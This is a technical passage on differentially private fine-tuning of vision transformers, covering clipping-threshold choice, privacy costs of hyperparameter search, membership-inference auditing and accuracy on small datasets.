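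The simplest advice is to fix C at 1 or below and tune only the learning rate. De and colleagues used C = 1 in all their experiments. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) recommend carefully tuning the noise multiplier "but not the clipping norm". Their four datasets had between 224,000 and 1.8 million images, so the noise in the averaged gradient was much smaller than it would be with a few thousand images.

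Even smaller values have also worked well. Mehta and colleagues used C = 0.005 when they trained only the head of a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 with DP-Adam and full batches. In *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023), Zhang, Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 steps at ε = 2. Their method corrects clipping bias by carrying an error term from step to step, but adds more noise. Small thresholds still worked best among values from 0.1 to 100.

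In some programs, C can be set too small. *DP-TBART* (2023), which trains a transformer to generate tables of data, found that performance stayed constant as C fell, then rapidly got worse. With Adam, a likely cause is the constant of about 10⁻⁸ that Adam adds to its estimate of gradient size before dividing by the sum. For the running example with batches of 500 and C = 10⁻⁶, the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so this constant would noticeably shrink the updates. The normalized update avoids this problem.

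A small fixed threshold can also seem to perform worse than it would with a retuned learning rate. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an ImageNet experiment in which accuracy fell from 45% to 31% when the threshold C doubled and to 0.1% when it quadrupled. In the standard update, the step grows with C, so much of this drop probably came from steps that were too large.

### Searching for a threshold without noise

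In *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different clipping thresholds C. Without noise, accuracy was highest for every C above 10, where gradients were apparently no longer being clipped. With noise, the best C was always below 10. The best combinations of C and learning rate had the same product, but extremely small thresholds with extremely high learning rates were less accurate and less stable.

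They recommend this procedure:

1. Find a good learning rate without privacy, for example on a public dataset.
2. Keep that learning rate, set σ to zero and try various values of C. Choose the smallest one whose accuracy stays close to the non-private accuracy.
3. Set σ for the privacy budget and search for the best learning rate at that C.
4. If there is time, try nearby values of both.

*How to DP-fy ML* gives nearly the same advice. It recommends the smallest C that reduces accuracy only slightly, and a smaller one when in doubt, because retuning the learning rate usually recovers most of the lost accuracy. Both versions require several training runs, which consume privacy budget if they use the private images.

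Rehn and colleagues object that gradients in a noiseless run can be very different from those in the private run. Without noise, the model soon fits most images and their gradients shrink, so a small C looks harmless. In a private run at low ε, more gradients stay large, and the same C clips them heavily. The procedure therefore suits tasks where the private model learns nearly as well as the non-private one.

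### Automatic clipping

Bu and colleagues remove the threshold altogether. They observed that in one fine-tuning task with the language model GPT-2, clipping shortened every gradient at every step. If it always does that, the normalized update just divides each gradient by its own length. Their preferred version, AUTO-S, adds a small constant γ, normally 0.01:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert+\gamma}.$$

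Each example's rescaled gradient always has a norm below 1, so the privacy guarantee is the same as with C = 1. The search then covers only the learning rate, which reduced the number of runs fivefold in experiments with the language model RoBERTa. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (Liu and Bu, 2025) also sets the learning rate automatically.

The constant γ preserves some information about gradient length, and Bu and colleagues prove that AUTO-S can reach a point where the true gradient is zero. Their proof assumes that the gradients of single images are distributed symmetrically around the true gradient. The records 0, 0 and 3 from the example violate this assumption, and AUTO-S settles at about x = 0.01 instead of 1. At γ = 0.01, AUTO-S rescales gradients of length 1 and 20 to lengths 0.990 and 0.9995, so for most images it acts like clipping with a very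 small threshold. It also multiplies nearly zero gradients by up to 100. A later method, DP-PSAC, reduces the weight of such gradients, according to *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026).

### Adaptive quantile clipping

A different approach lets C follow the gradients during training. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, choose a target fraction γ, such as 0.5 for the median, and after each step apply

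$$C\leftarrow C-\eta_C(\bar b-\gamma),$$

where $\bar b$ is the fraction of gradients no longer than C and $\eta_C$ sets the speed. (This γ has nothing to do with the constant in AUTO-S.) If 80% of the gradients are shorter than C = 1 and the target is 50%, then $\eta_C$ = 0.2 lowers C to 0.94. A geometric version multiplies C by $e^{-\eta_C(\bar b-\gamma)}$ instead. In federated learning, where the method clips each user's update, a median target matched the best fixed threshold on five of six tasks.

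The fraction $\bar b$ leaks some information about the private images, so it needs noise too, but not much. In a full-batch run on the running example's 5,000 images, adding noise with a standard deviation of 200 to the count changes the fraction by about 4 percentage points per step. Keeping the total privacy loss the same only requires raising the gradient noise multiplier from 37.3 to 38.0.

The starting value of C matters more than the target fraction or the adaptation speed. If C starts at 1 and every gradient has a norm of about 10, the geometric version with $\eta_C$ = 0.2 takes 23 steps to reach that norm, nearly a quarter of a 100-step run. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) also treats the starting value as critical, and reports that the target fraction and adaptation speed had little effect on accuracy in a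 test with logistic regression on census data.

*On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) proves that making C follow the median gradient length does not remove clipping bias. For the records 0, 0 and 3, the median gradient length at any x between 0 and 1.5 is x itself. The clipped gradients are x, x and −x, so training pushes x to 0, even further from the correct answer than with a fixed C of 1. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that changing the target fraction over time can control the bias, but a higher target also raises C and adds more noise.

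The same drift can harm minorities. As the model learns the majority of images, their gradients shrink and the median falls, so clipping removes more and more of the gradients from the remaining hard images. Bounded adaptive clipping prevents this by setting a lower limit on C, but the user must also choose that limit. Rehn and colleagues expect similar difficulties at low ε, where gradient lengths often form two separate groups. For example, if 60% of gradients have lengths near 2 and 40% have lengths near 25, the median is about 2, and clipping to it leaves the hard group's gradients with only about 8% of their length.

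Adaptive clipping with a single threshold seems to give only a small gain over a fixed value. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) reports increases from 91.5 to 92.2 and from 92.0 to 92.6 in two comparisons, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Adaptation helped more when each layer had its own threshold, with increases from 89.4 to 92.0 and from 89.7 to 92.4. Adaptive clipping is most useful with per-layer thresholds because tuning dozens of them by hand would be impractical.

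### Experiments on easy and hard tasks

Rehn and colleagues tested whether one threshold suits every task. They fine-tuned ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base with FiLM and DP-Adam at δ = 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-100, SUN397 and Cassava. Cassava contains about 6,000 photographs of cassava plants in five disease classes. Class sizes vary greatly within both SUN397 and Cassava. For ViT-Tiny on SUN397, they tried all 640 combinations of eight thresholds from 0.1 to 42, eight learning rates and ten batch sizes. For the full CIFAR-100, they tried thresholds from 0.00001 to 10.

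On SUN397, the best C for ViT-Tiny was larger at low ε than at high ε, and at ε = 0.25 it was larger than the best C for ViT-Base. Measurements of gradient length support the explanation from the toy case. Gradients became longer as ε fell, whether C was fixed at 0.1, 1 or 42. Small thresholds reduced the retained weight of the hardest classes most. A larger C raised accuracy on those classes and slightly lowered it on the easy ones.

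The comparison with AUTO-S shows how much accuracy a very small threshold can cost. These are accuracies (%) for ViT-Tiny, averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones:

| Dataset | ε | AUTO-S | Tuned C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 2.7 |
| SUN397 | 1 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 2.6 |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4 | 63.7 | 3.3 |
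| Cassava | 1 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 1.0 |
| Cassava | 8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 0.1 |

AUTO-S is nearly as good as a tuned threshold on CIFAR-100 and at high ε, but clearly worse on SUN397 and Cassava at ε = 0.5. Rehn and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for both methods, but chose from several times as many combinations for the tuned threshold. They also merged the validation images into the training set and apparently compared settings on the test images. The best of many results is usually a little too high, which could explain the differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points. It is unlikely to explain the differences of around 3 points, where the two methods' results do not overlap across three repeated runs.

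Other training methods gave similar results. With LoRA on SUN397, ViT-Tiny at ε = 1 did best with C around 10, while ViT-Base at ε = 8 did slightly better with a small C and was stable across the whole range. A text classifier trained with LoRA also did best with a larger C at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, although the differences in accuracy were small. With DP-SGD instead of DP-Adam, small thresholds again reduced the weight of the hardest classes the most.

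### The exception of full fine-tuning

When Rehn and colleagues trained all the weights on SUN397, with clipping thresholds C up to 75, a very large C was best on both the easy task (ViT-Base at ε = 8) and the hard one (ViT-Tiny at ε = 0.5). Full fine-tuning trains 50 to 200 times as many parameters as the lighter methods, and all of them contribute to the gradient's length. Most gradients were longer than 42, the largest threshold in the FiLM experiments. More noise lowered the best C slightly, but it remained large.

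This finding contradicts the recommendation to use a much smaller C for larger models, which came from minimizing squared error. But it may not apply to every network, because De and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of convolutional networks with C = 1 and still got high accuracy. For full fine-tuning of a vision transformer, comparing C = 1 with a value around 50 is sensible.

### Choosing a threshold for a new task

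The experiments suggest these starting points:

| Situation | Threshold to try |
|---|---|
| Head, FiLM or LoRA, with a strong backbone, similar class sizes, and many images or a high ε | Fixed C of 1 or below, or automatic clipping |
| Head, FiLM or LoRA, with a weak backbone, many hard or rare classes, or a low ε | C around 10 as well as 1 |
| All weights of a vision transformer | C around 50 as well as 1 |
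| A separate threshold for each layer | Adaptive clipping, with a lower limit if rare classes matter |
| A public dataset of similar difficulty is available | Search on that dataset with the noise switched on |

In the last case, "similar difficulty" includes the number of images and the privacy budget, because both affect how well the noisy model fits.

The running example has a strong backbone, ViT-B/16, and 100 classes of equal size, which make the task easier. But with only 5,000 images at ε = 1, the noise in the averaged gradient is ten times as large as with 50,000 images at the same budget. That is well above the noise in the CIFAR-100 rows of the last accuracy table, so the small differences between those rows don't show that a small C is harmless here. A reasonable plan is to compare C = 1 and C = 10 on a public set of the same size, with the same noise and a separate learning-rate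 search for each. For ordinary photographs, a tenth of CIFAR-100 would do. If no comparable public set exists, C = 1 with the normalized update is a defensible default, provided that accuracy on rare or difficult classes is not the main concern.

### Averaging augmented copies before clipping

Random crops and mirror images usually improve training without privacy. De and colleagues found that using one random version of each image per step lowered accuracy with DP-SGD, probably because it made the gradients more variable. Using several versions of each image in the same step helped, as long as they averaged the gradients first:

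$$\text{contribution of image } i=\mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}g_{i,j}\right).$$

Here $g_{i,j}$ is the gradient of the j-th augmented copy and K is the number of copies. The contribution has length at most C for any K, so the required noise does not depend on K. Clipping each copy separately and summing the results would require K times as much noise for the same guarantee.

Clipping each copy's gradient before averaging would also keep the contribution within C, but it would shrink the part the copies share more than necessary. Suppose C = 1 and two copies have the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). Clipping first gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which average to (0.6, 0). Averaging first gives (3, 0), which is then clipped to (1, 0). The parts that differ cancel before clipping, so the shared part is about 1.67 times as long with the same noise.

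Using 16 copies of each image raised validation accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4% for a 40-layer Wide-ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. With a 16-layer version, accuracy kept improving up to 32 copies, the largest number tested. Berrada and colleagues also average the copies' gradients before clipping.

Using 16 copies of each image takes more computing time, because the program must compute 16 times as many image gradients. When only the head is trained, the program can prepare a fixed set of copies and store their features. The running example would need 80,000 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 250 megabytes. The copies may help less than they do in training from scratch, because a pretrained backbone already gives similar features for a picture and its mirror image, and at ε = 1 the privacy noise is a much larger problem than the variation between copies.

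## Paying for hyperparameter search and checking the run

Comparing two clipping thresholds at eight learning rates takes 16 training runs. If all of them use the private images, the released model depends on all 16, but the accountant's ε = 1 covers only one. Most published accuracies are reported with an ε that leaves out the search. Tobaben and colleagues, for example, tried 20 settings on the private images before each final run and did not count those trials. They note that De, Mehta, Sander and their colleagues had done the same.

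### Why the best of many runs leaks more

The choice of hyperparameters can reveal whether someone's data was used in training. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier without privacy on 40 points and tuned the weight on misclassified points. After they added eight outliers, the best weight was about 8, whereas without the outliers, raising the weight only hurt accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen weight could tell whether the outliers were in the data. Tuning without privacy and then training once with DP-SGD therefore leaves the choice of hyperparameters outside the privacy guarantee.

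Running every trial with DP-SGD narrows the gap between the ε of a single trial and the ε of the whole search, but does not close it. Suppose each trial satisfies ε = 1 and gets either a high or a low score. A trial scores low 20% of the time when a certain image is in the data and 54% of the time when it is not. The second rate is about e times the first, which is just within the guarantee. If the search runs ten trials and releases the best, the released score is low only when all ten are low. This happens in 0.2% of searches without the image and in one in ten million with it. The ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the search has ε = 10.

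Papernot and Steinke show that, for a fixed number of trials m, no general rule can guarantee a privacy bound below mε. DP-SGD with Gaussian noise does better because its privacy losses partly cancel, and an accountant can treat the trials as one long run. In the full-batch version of the running example, one run has μ = 0.268, so 20 trials have μ = 0.268 × √20 = 1.20, which gives ε = 5.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

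### Running a random number of trials

Papernot and Steinke, building on work by Liu and Talwar, reduce the cost by making the number of trials random:

1. List the candidate settings and calibrate σ so that each has the same privacy level.
2. Draw the number of trials K from a chosen distribution.
3. For each trial, pick a candidate at random and train with it. The same candidate may come up twice.
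4. Release the best model and its settings. Keep K and the other results secret.

A low best score is now weak evidence, because the search may simply have run few trials. In the example with high and low scores, if K follows the logarithmic distribution with a mean of ten, the best score is low in 21% of searches without the image and 6% of searches with it. The ratio is 3.5 instead of 22,000.

The full-batch run gives a worked cost. Its Rényi divergence of order α is ρα with ρ = μ²/2 = 0.0359. For the logarithmic distribution with parameter γ, the whole search has a divergence of at most

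$$\rho(\alpha-1)+\frac{\log \mathbb{E}[K]}{\alpha-1}+2\sqrt{\rho\log(1/\gamma)}$$

when α is large enough. A mean of 20 trials requires γ = 0.011. At α = 19, the three terms are 0.646, 0.166 and 0.805, which add up to 1.62. The improved conversion turns this into ε = 2.04. The same calculation for two other distributions gives:

| Number of trials | ε of the whole search | Chance of five trials or fewer |
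|---|---|---|
| One run, no search | 1.0 | |
| Exactly 20 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, mean 20 | 2.0 | 49% |
| Geometric, mean 20 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Poisson, mean 20 | 2.9 | below 0.01% |

The distribution that uses the least privacy budget is also the least reliable. Even the Poisson version has a 29% chance of never trying a given candidate out of 16.

The best way to account for a hyperparameter search can depend on the run. *How to DP-fy ML* works through 100 one-epoch trials on a million examples, each with ε = 0.59. Composing them gives a total ε of 4.62. Running a random number of trials with a mean of 100 gives 2.42 if that number follows a logarithmic distribution, 2.63 for Poisson and 2.76 for geometric. It prefers Poisson in this case because the number of trials stays close to 100.

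If the whole search in the running example must stay within ε = 1, each trial needs about twice the noise, even with the logarithmic distribution. The released model is then about as accurate as a single run at ε = 0.5. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 raised the VTAB-1k averages by eight or nine percentage points, so halving ε probably lowers accuracy substantially too. A private search of this kind is worthwhile only if the default settings are bad.

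Scoring each trial by its exact validation accuracy reveals something about the validation images. Adding Gaussian noise to the number of correct answers protects them. With 1,500 validation images, noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 gives each image the same μ per trial as a training image. The resulting noise in the accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.25 percentage points.

The other condition is that earlier results must not influence later trials. Bayesian optimization, which Tobaben and colleagues used, violates this condition because it chooses each setting based on earlier results. The bounds for a random number of trials therefore do not apply, but composition still does, giving ε = 5.4 in this example. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) extends private tuning to trials whose privacy loss depends on their output.

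### Searching on a subsample

In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) reduce both privacy loss and computation by searching on a random tenth of the private data. The search reveals nothing about images outside that tenth. They use the random-trials method on the subset, then train the final model on either the remaining data or the full dataset.

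Koskela and Kulkarni keep σ, C, q and T the same when they move to the larger dataset, which makes batches ten times larger and the noise in the average gradient ten times smaller. For DP-SGD, they multiply the learning rate by ten so that the parameters receive the same noise as before. For DP-Adam, keeping the learning rate unchanged worked better.

With 15 expected trials, this takes about a sixth of the gradient computations of a search on all the data. It also gave higher accuracy for the same total ε on CIFAR-10, two other image datasets and a set of film reviews. None of the networks tested was a vision transformer, and all the datasets had tens of thousands of examples. A tenth of the running example is 500 images, or five per class. Tobaben and colleagues found that private accuracy is poor with ten shots or fewer, so it would be hard to tell good settings from bad ones using this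 subset.

### The linear scaling rule

A hyperparameter search can use less of the privacy budget if the best settings follow a known pattern. In *DP-RAFT*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) train only the head, with full batches, C = 1 and momentum. They found that the best total step size, η × T, grows linearly with ε. The split between η and T matters little. In one test on CIFAR-100, 10 steps at η = 0.5 gave 70.2% accuracy and 50 steps at η = 0.1 gave 71.2%.

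The accounting formulas suggest a reason. With full batches, σ is √T/μ, so after T steps the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma\sqrt T}{N}=\frac{\eta T}{\mu N}.$$

Keeping this constant requires ηT to be proportional to μ, which is itself nearly proportional to ε in this range.

*DP-RAFT* reports these accuracies (%) for three vision transformers fine-tuned on the full training sets. BEiT and BEiT v2 were pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

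| Network | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, no privacy | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 98.3 | 98.4 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| BEiT | 98.3 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 90.1 |
| BEiT v2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 91.6 |

The reported results are the best from a grid search, and the stated ε apparently does not include that search. A later version does include it. That version runs three trials at each of two very small budgets, fits a line through the best total step sizes, and extrapolates to the final run. This takes seven runs in total, while a full grid might need 100. In one comparison using a private gradient-free optimizer, this method reached 83.0%, random search 82.5% and the full grid 83.9%.

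For the running example, three trials at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.2 would leave μ = 0.240 for the final run, so σ would rise by only 12%. But with 5,000 images in 100 classes, a model trained at ε = 0.1 would probably do little better than chance, and a line through two such points would be useless. Trials at larger budgets would be more informative but would use more of the total budget. The rule is therefore attractive for datasets with tens of thousands of images, but it may not work with only a few thousand.

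### Tuning on public data

When similar public data is available, *How to DP-fy ML* recommends the simplest solution, which is to do the whole search on that data and use the private images for one run. The search then uses none of the privacy budget, and it can include as many trials, repeats and diagnostic tests as computing resources allow.

The public set has to match the private one in difficulty as well as subject, because Rehn and colleagues found that the best batch size and clipping threshold change with difficulty. For the running example, a matching public set has about 5,000 images and 100 classes, and the runs on it use the same σ, q and T as the final run.

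Tuning hyperparameters on a smaller network also saves computing time. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) gives a rule for transferring them from small networks to large ones. The rule itself uses no data, but if the small networks train on private images, their privacy loss adds to that of the final run.

If there is no suitable public dataset, published defaults are the next choice. For a few thousand images at ε = 1, they seem better than a private search.

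### Finding out why accuracy is poor

The following tests help determine whether a run failed because of the noise, the clipping, or something unrelated to privacy. They should use the public set, because runs with σ = 0 have no privacy guarantee and the logged quantities also leak information.

1. Train with neither clipping nor noise.
2. Set σ to zero and keep the clipping threshold C.
3. Restore σ and raise C until it clips almost no gradients. The noise grows along with C, so retune the learning rate.

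| No clipping, no noise | Clipping only | Noise, almost no clipping | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Unsuitable features, wrong labels or preprocessing, a bad learning rate, or too few steps |
| Good | Poor | Better than the original run | C too small, or a learning rate meant for a larger C |
| Good | Good | Better than the original run | Clipping that does harm only under noise, when more gradients stay long |
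| Good | Good | No better | Noise |

In the last case, changing C will not help much. More images, a better-matched backbone, fewer trained parameters or a larger ε might help. A larger batch might also help if σ is below 2.

Logging the share of clipped gradients shows the effect of the clipping norm C. If the share stays near 100%, lowering C further changes nothing. If it is near zero, C only adds unnecessary noise. Logging the share for each class shows whether clipping mainly affects rare classes.

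The noise-to-signal ratio is the length of the noise vector divided by the length of the averaged, clipped gradient. In the running example with FiLM and C = 1, the noise should have length 2.7. If the logged noise length is 8.5, the program is probably splitting each batch into ten chunks and adding noise to every chunk instead of once per batch.

With a signal of length 0.1, the noise-to-signal ratio is 27. The noise in any single direction is what matters here, and it is 27/√115,300, or about 0.08, times the signal. If this multiple exceeds √T, which is 10 here, even a gradient that never changes direction will not rise above the accumulated noise by the end of the run. A small multiple doesn't guarantee success, because the signal still has to separate 100 classes.

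Tobaben and colleagues found that non-private models fit nearly all their training images, while training and test accuracy are both lower and close together at low ε. If both are low and similar, the likely cause is noise, clipping or too little training, and adding dropout or weight decay would reduce accuracy further.

A large gap between training and test accuracy is suspicious at low ε, because the privacy guarantee limits how much including an image in the training set can raise the probability that the model classifies it correctly. If test accuracy is 50%, a run with μ = 0.268 can have an average training accuracy of at most about 61%. A training accuracy of 90% would mean that the noise is missing or wrongly scaled, or that the test images come from a different source.

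One poor result may also be bad luck, because DP-SGD's noise makes single runs vary more than usual. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, retested 11 recent techniques for private image classification. They matched the original results for all 11, but only seven delivered the full claimed improvement on other datasets or networks. Some of the original papers had reported only one run. Bao and Bindschaedler therefore compare methods over repeated, paired runs and test whether the difference is statistically significant.

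### What epsilon means for an attacker

A membership inference attack takes an image and a finished model and guesses whether the image was in the training set. Papers on these attacks call the detection rate the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false alarm rate the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition of differential privacy, applied in both directions, limits every such attack:

$$\text{TPR}\le\min\!\big(e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,\;\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})\big).$$

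At a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 0.27% for ε = 1, 0.74% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

An attack's success at low false-positive rates matters most because it shows whether the attacker can confidently identify people in the training data. Tobaben and colleagues tested this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains 256 "shadow" models, some with a given image and some without, and records the loss on that image in each group. The attacker then checks which group the real model's loss resembles. This requires only the model's outputs, knowledge of the training method and access to similar images.

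The attack targeted a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with ten images per class. When only the head was trained, without differential privacy, the attack identified 82.2% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the tested images were in the training set, 99.9% of the images it flagged would be training images. With FiLM at ε = 2, it identified only 0.3% at the same false positive rate, so it would flag few images, and a quarter of those would not be training images.

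FiLM was less vulnerable than the head alone in the non-private models, but the two differed little when trained with DP-SGD, so DP-SGD caused most of this drop.

With δ = 1/1,000, as in this experiment, the guarantee at ε = 2 would have allowed a true positive rate of 0.84% instead of 0.3% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. At an FPR of 1%, it would have allowed 7.5%, and the attack achieved 2.5%. The model may leak less than the guarantee allows, or a better attack may exist.

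Reconstructing an unknown training image is much harder than testing whether a known image was in the training set. *How to DP-fy ML* cites experiments in which even values of ε between 100 and 10,000 made reconstruction considerably less effective. These results are relevant if reconstruction is the only concern, but they provide little evidence about membership inference.

### Audits

As in the audits of shuffled training, an auditor plants a conspicuous record, called a canary, and turns an attack's success at detecting it into a lower bound on ε. Rearranging the first part of the limit above gives

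$$\varepsilon\ge\log\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

An audit that finds a lower bound on ε above the stated value proves that value wrong. Audits are therefore good at catching mistakes such as missing noise, wrong inputs to the accountant, or shuffled batches.

A low audit result doesn't prove that the privacy guarantee holds. The LiRA results at ε = 2 give a lower bound of only log((0.025 − 0.001)/0.01) = 0.88 before allowing for sampling error, and a stronger attack might give 1.9. The number of runs also limits how large an ε the audit can detect. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without. At 95% confidence for each rate, the true FPR could still be 0.3% and the true TPR 99.7%, so the audit can show only that ε is at least 5.8, even if the program adds no noise. Newer methods plant many canaries in a single run, which takes much less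 computing.

The proof for DP-SGD assumes that every intermediate model is public, but most people release only the last one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence suggesting that this doesn't make the true ε much smaller. Under several kinds of access, audits have come within about 30% of the proved value. In earlier work, audits nearly matched the proved value even when the attacker could see only the final model and plant only an ordinary input image.

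Modi and colleagues then deliberately widen the gap between the proved ε and the audited ε. During training, their method scores each example using the current private model and leaves out the most suspicious ones. An example's score depends on the others only through that model, so the proved ε stays the same. The audited ε falls to nearly zero with a negligible loss of accuracy.

This could be a real gain in privacy, but most canaries are mislabelled or unusual images, the kind such a filter removes. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the true ε is smaller than theory predicts or the audits miss some leakage. They also tested canaries designed to evade the filter, and it still lowered the audited ε. When they checked whether the filter exposed other images instead, they found none as exposed as a canary is under ordinary DP-SGD. Future attacks may be stronger, so the proved ε is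 still the number to publish as the guarantee.

*How to DP-fy ML* suggests that an audit may help justify giving people access to a model's predictions if the proved ε is between 1 and 10 and the strongest known attack demonstrates only a tenth of that value. The audit does not replace the proof, because someone may find a stronger attack after the release.

### What to report

The same guide lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a privacy claim. This table fills in its items for the running example and adds the settings needed to recompute ε:

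| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Who handles the raw data | A trusted trainer, who adds the noise during training |
| What the guarantee covers | All 100 noisy updates, and so the final model |
| What it leaves out | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k |
| How the settings were chosen | On a public set of 5,000 images; after any private search, a second ε that includes it |
| Unit of protection | One image and its label, with at most one image per person |
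| Adjacency | Add/remove |
| Guarantee | ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Accountant | PRV, upper bound, with software version and error tolerance |
| Inputs to the accountant | σ = 3.94, q = 0.1, T = 100 |
| Batches as actually drawn | Poisson, with the noisy sum divided by a fixed 500; for shuffled batches, also the ε without subsampling |
| Other training settings | Backbone, trained parameters, C, optimizer and learning rate |
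| Accuracy | Test accuracy, with the number of runs and their spread |
| Code | Training and accounting code, preferably built on a standard library |

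## How much accuracy to expect on small datasets

Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned the same ViT-B/16 with FiLM on 5,000 images from each of three datasets. At ε = 1, it classified 96.9% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, 53.5% on CIFAR-100 and 43.7% on SVHN. Without privacy, the figures were 98.7%, 90.6% and 93.6%. Privacy therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 to 50 percentage points, even with the same number of images and the same privacy budget. CIFAR-10 has ten easy classes with 500 images each. CIFAR-100 has only 50 images per class, and SVHN's house numbers look unlike the pretraining images.

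### Accuracy by number of images per class

These figures come from a large set of experiments that Tobaben and colleagues published in 2023. For each dataset size and ε, they drew training images at random, tuned the hyperparameters in 20 trials that were not counted toward the privacy budget, and averaged three final runs. They trained with DP-Adam for up to 200 epochs, without image augmentation, and set δ to 1/N. The newer studies below do not cover the same range of small datasets.

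The next three tables give test accuracy (%) for ViT-B/16 with FiLM. The columns are the numbers of training images per class.

| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
| ε = 2 | 11.4 | 21.5 | 37.5 | 74.5 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| ε = 4 | 13.3 | 37.7 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 97.5 |
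| ε = 8 | 16.4 | 51.4 | 71.5 | 89.4 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| No privacy | 67.0 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.7 |

| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 22.4 | 53.5 | 71.6 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| ε = 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 51.4 | 69.1 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| ε = 4 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 66.2 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
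| ε = 8 | 2.7 | 25.6 | 53.3 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| No privacy | 42.1 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.9 |

| SVHN | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 43.7 |
| ε = 2 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 23.5 | 41.0 | 68.6 |
| ε = 4 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 30.3 | 64.8 | 77.5 |
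| ε = 8 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| No privacy | 12.6 | 22.1 | 31.0 | 65.9 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 93.6 |

With ten or fewer images per class, private accuracy is poor on all three datasets. With 100 images per class, CIFAR-10 is within nine points of its non-private accuracy even at ε = 1, and CIFAR-100 is within 20. On SVHN, the model has still learned very little. For comparison, a classifier that always answered "1", the most common digit in the SVHN test images, would be right about 20% of the time.

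Differences of a point or two in these tables mean little. Non-private accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by a point when the images per class double from 250 to 500, which is probably an accident of tuning. The 95% intervals are mostly within five points, but the widest private one (CIFAR-10, five images per class, ε = 8) is ±11 points.

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve down each column as ε increases. The model learns almost nothing at very small ε, then accuracy climbs steeply and levels off near the non-private value. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) fits two S-shaped curves, the sigmoid and the Gompertz, to the accuracy of a ViT trained with FiLM for 40 epochs at δ = 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-100, SVHN, the scene dataset SUN and a set of tissue images.

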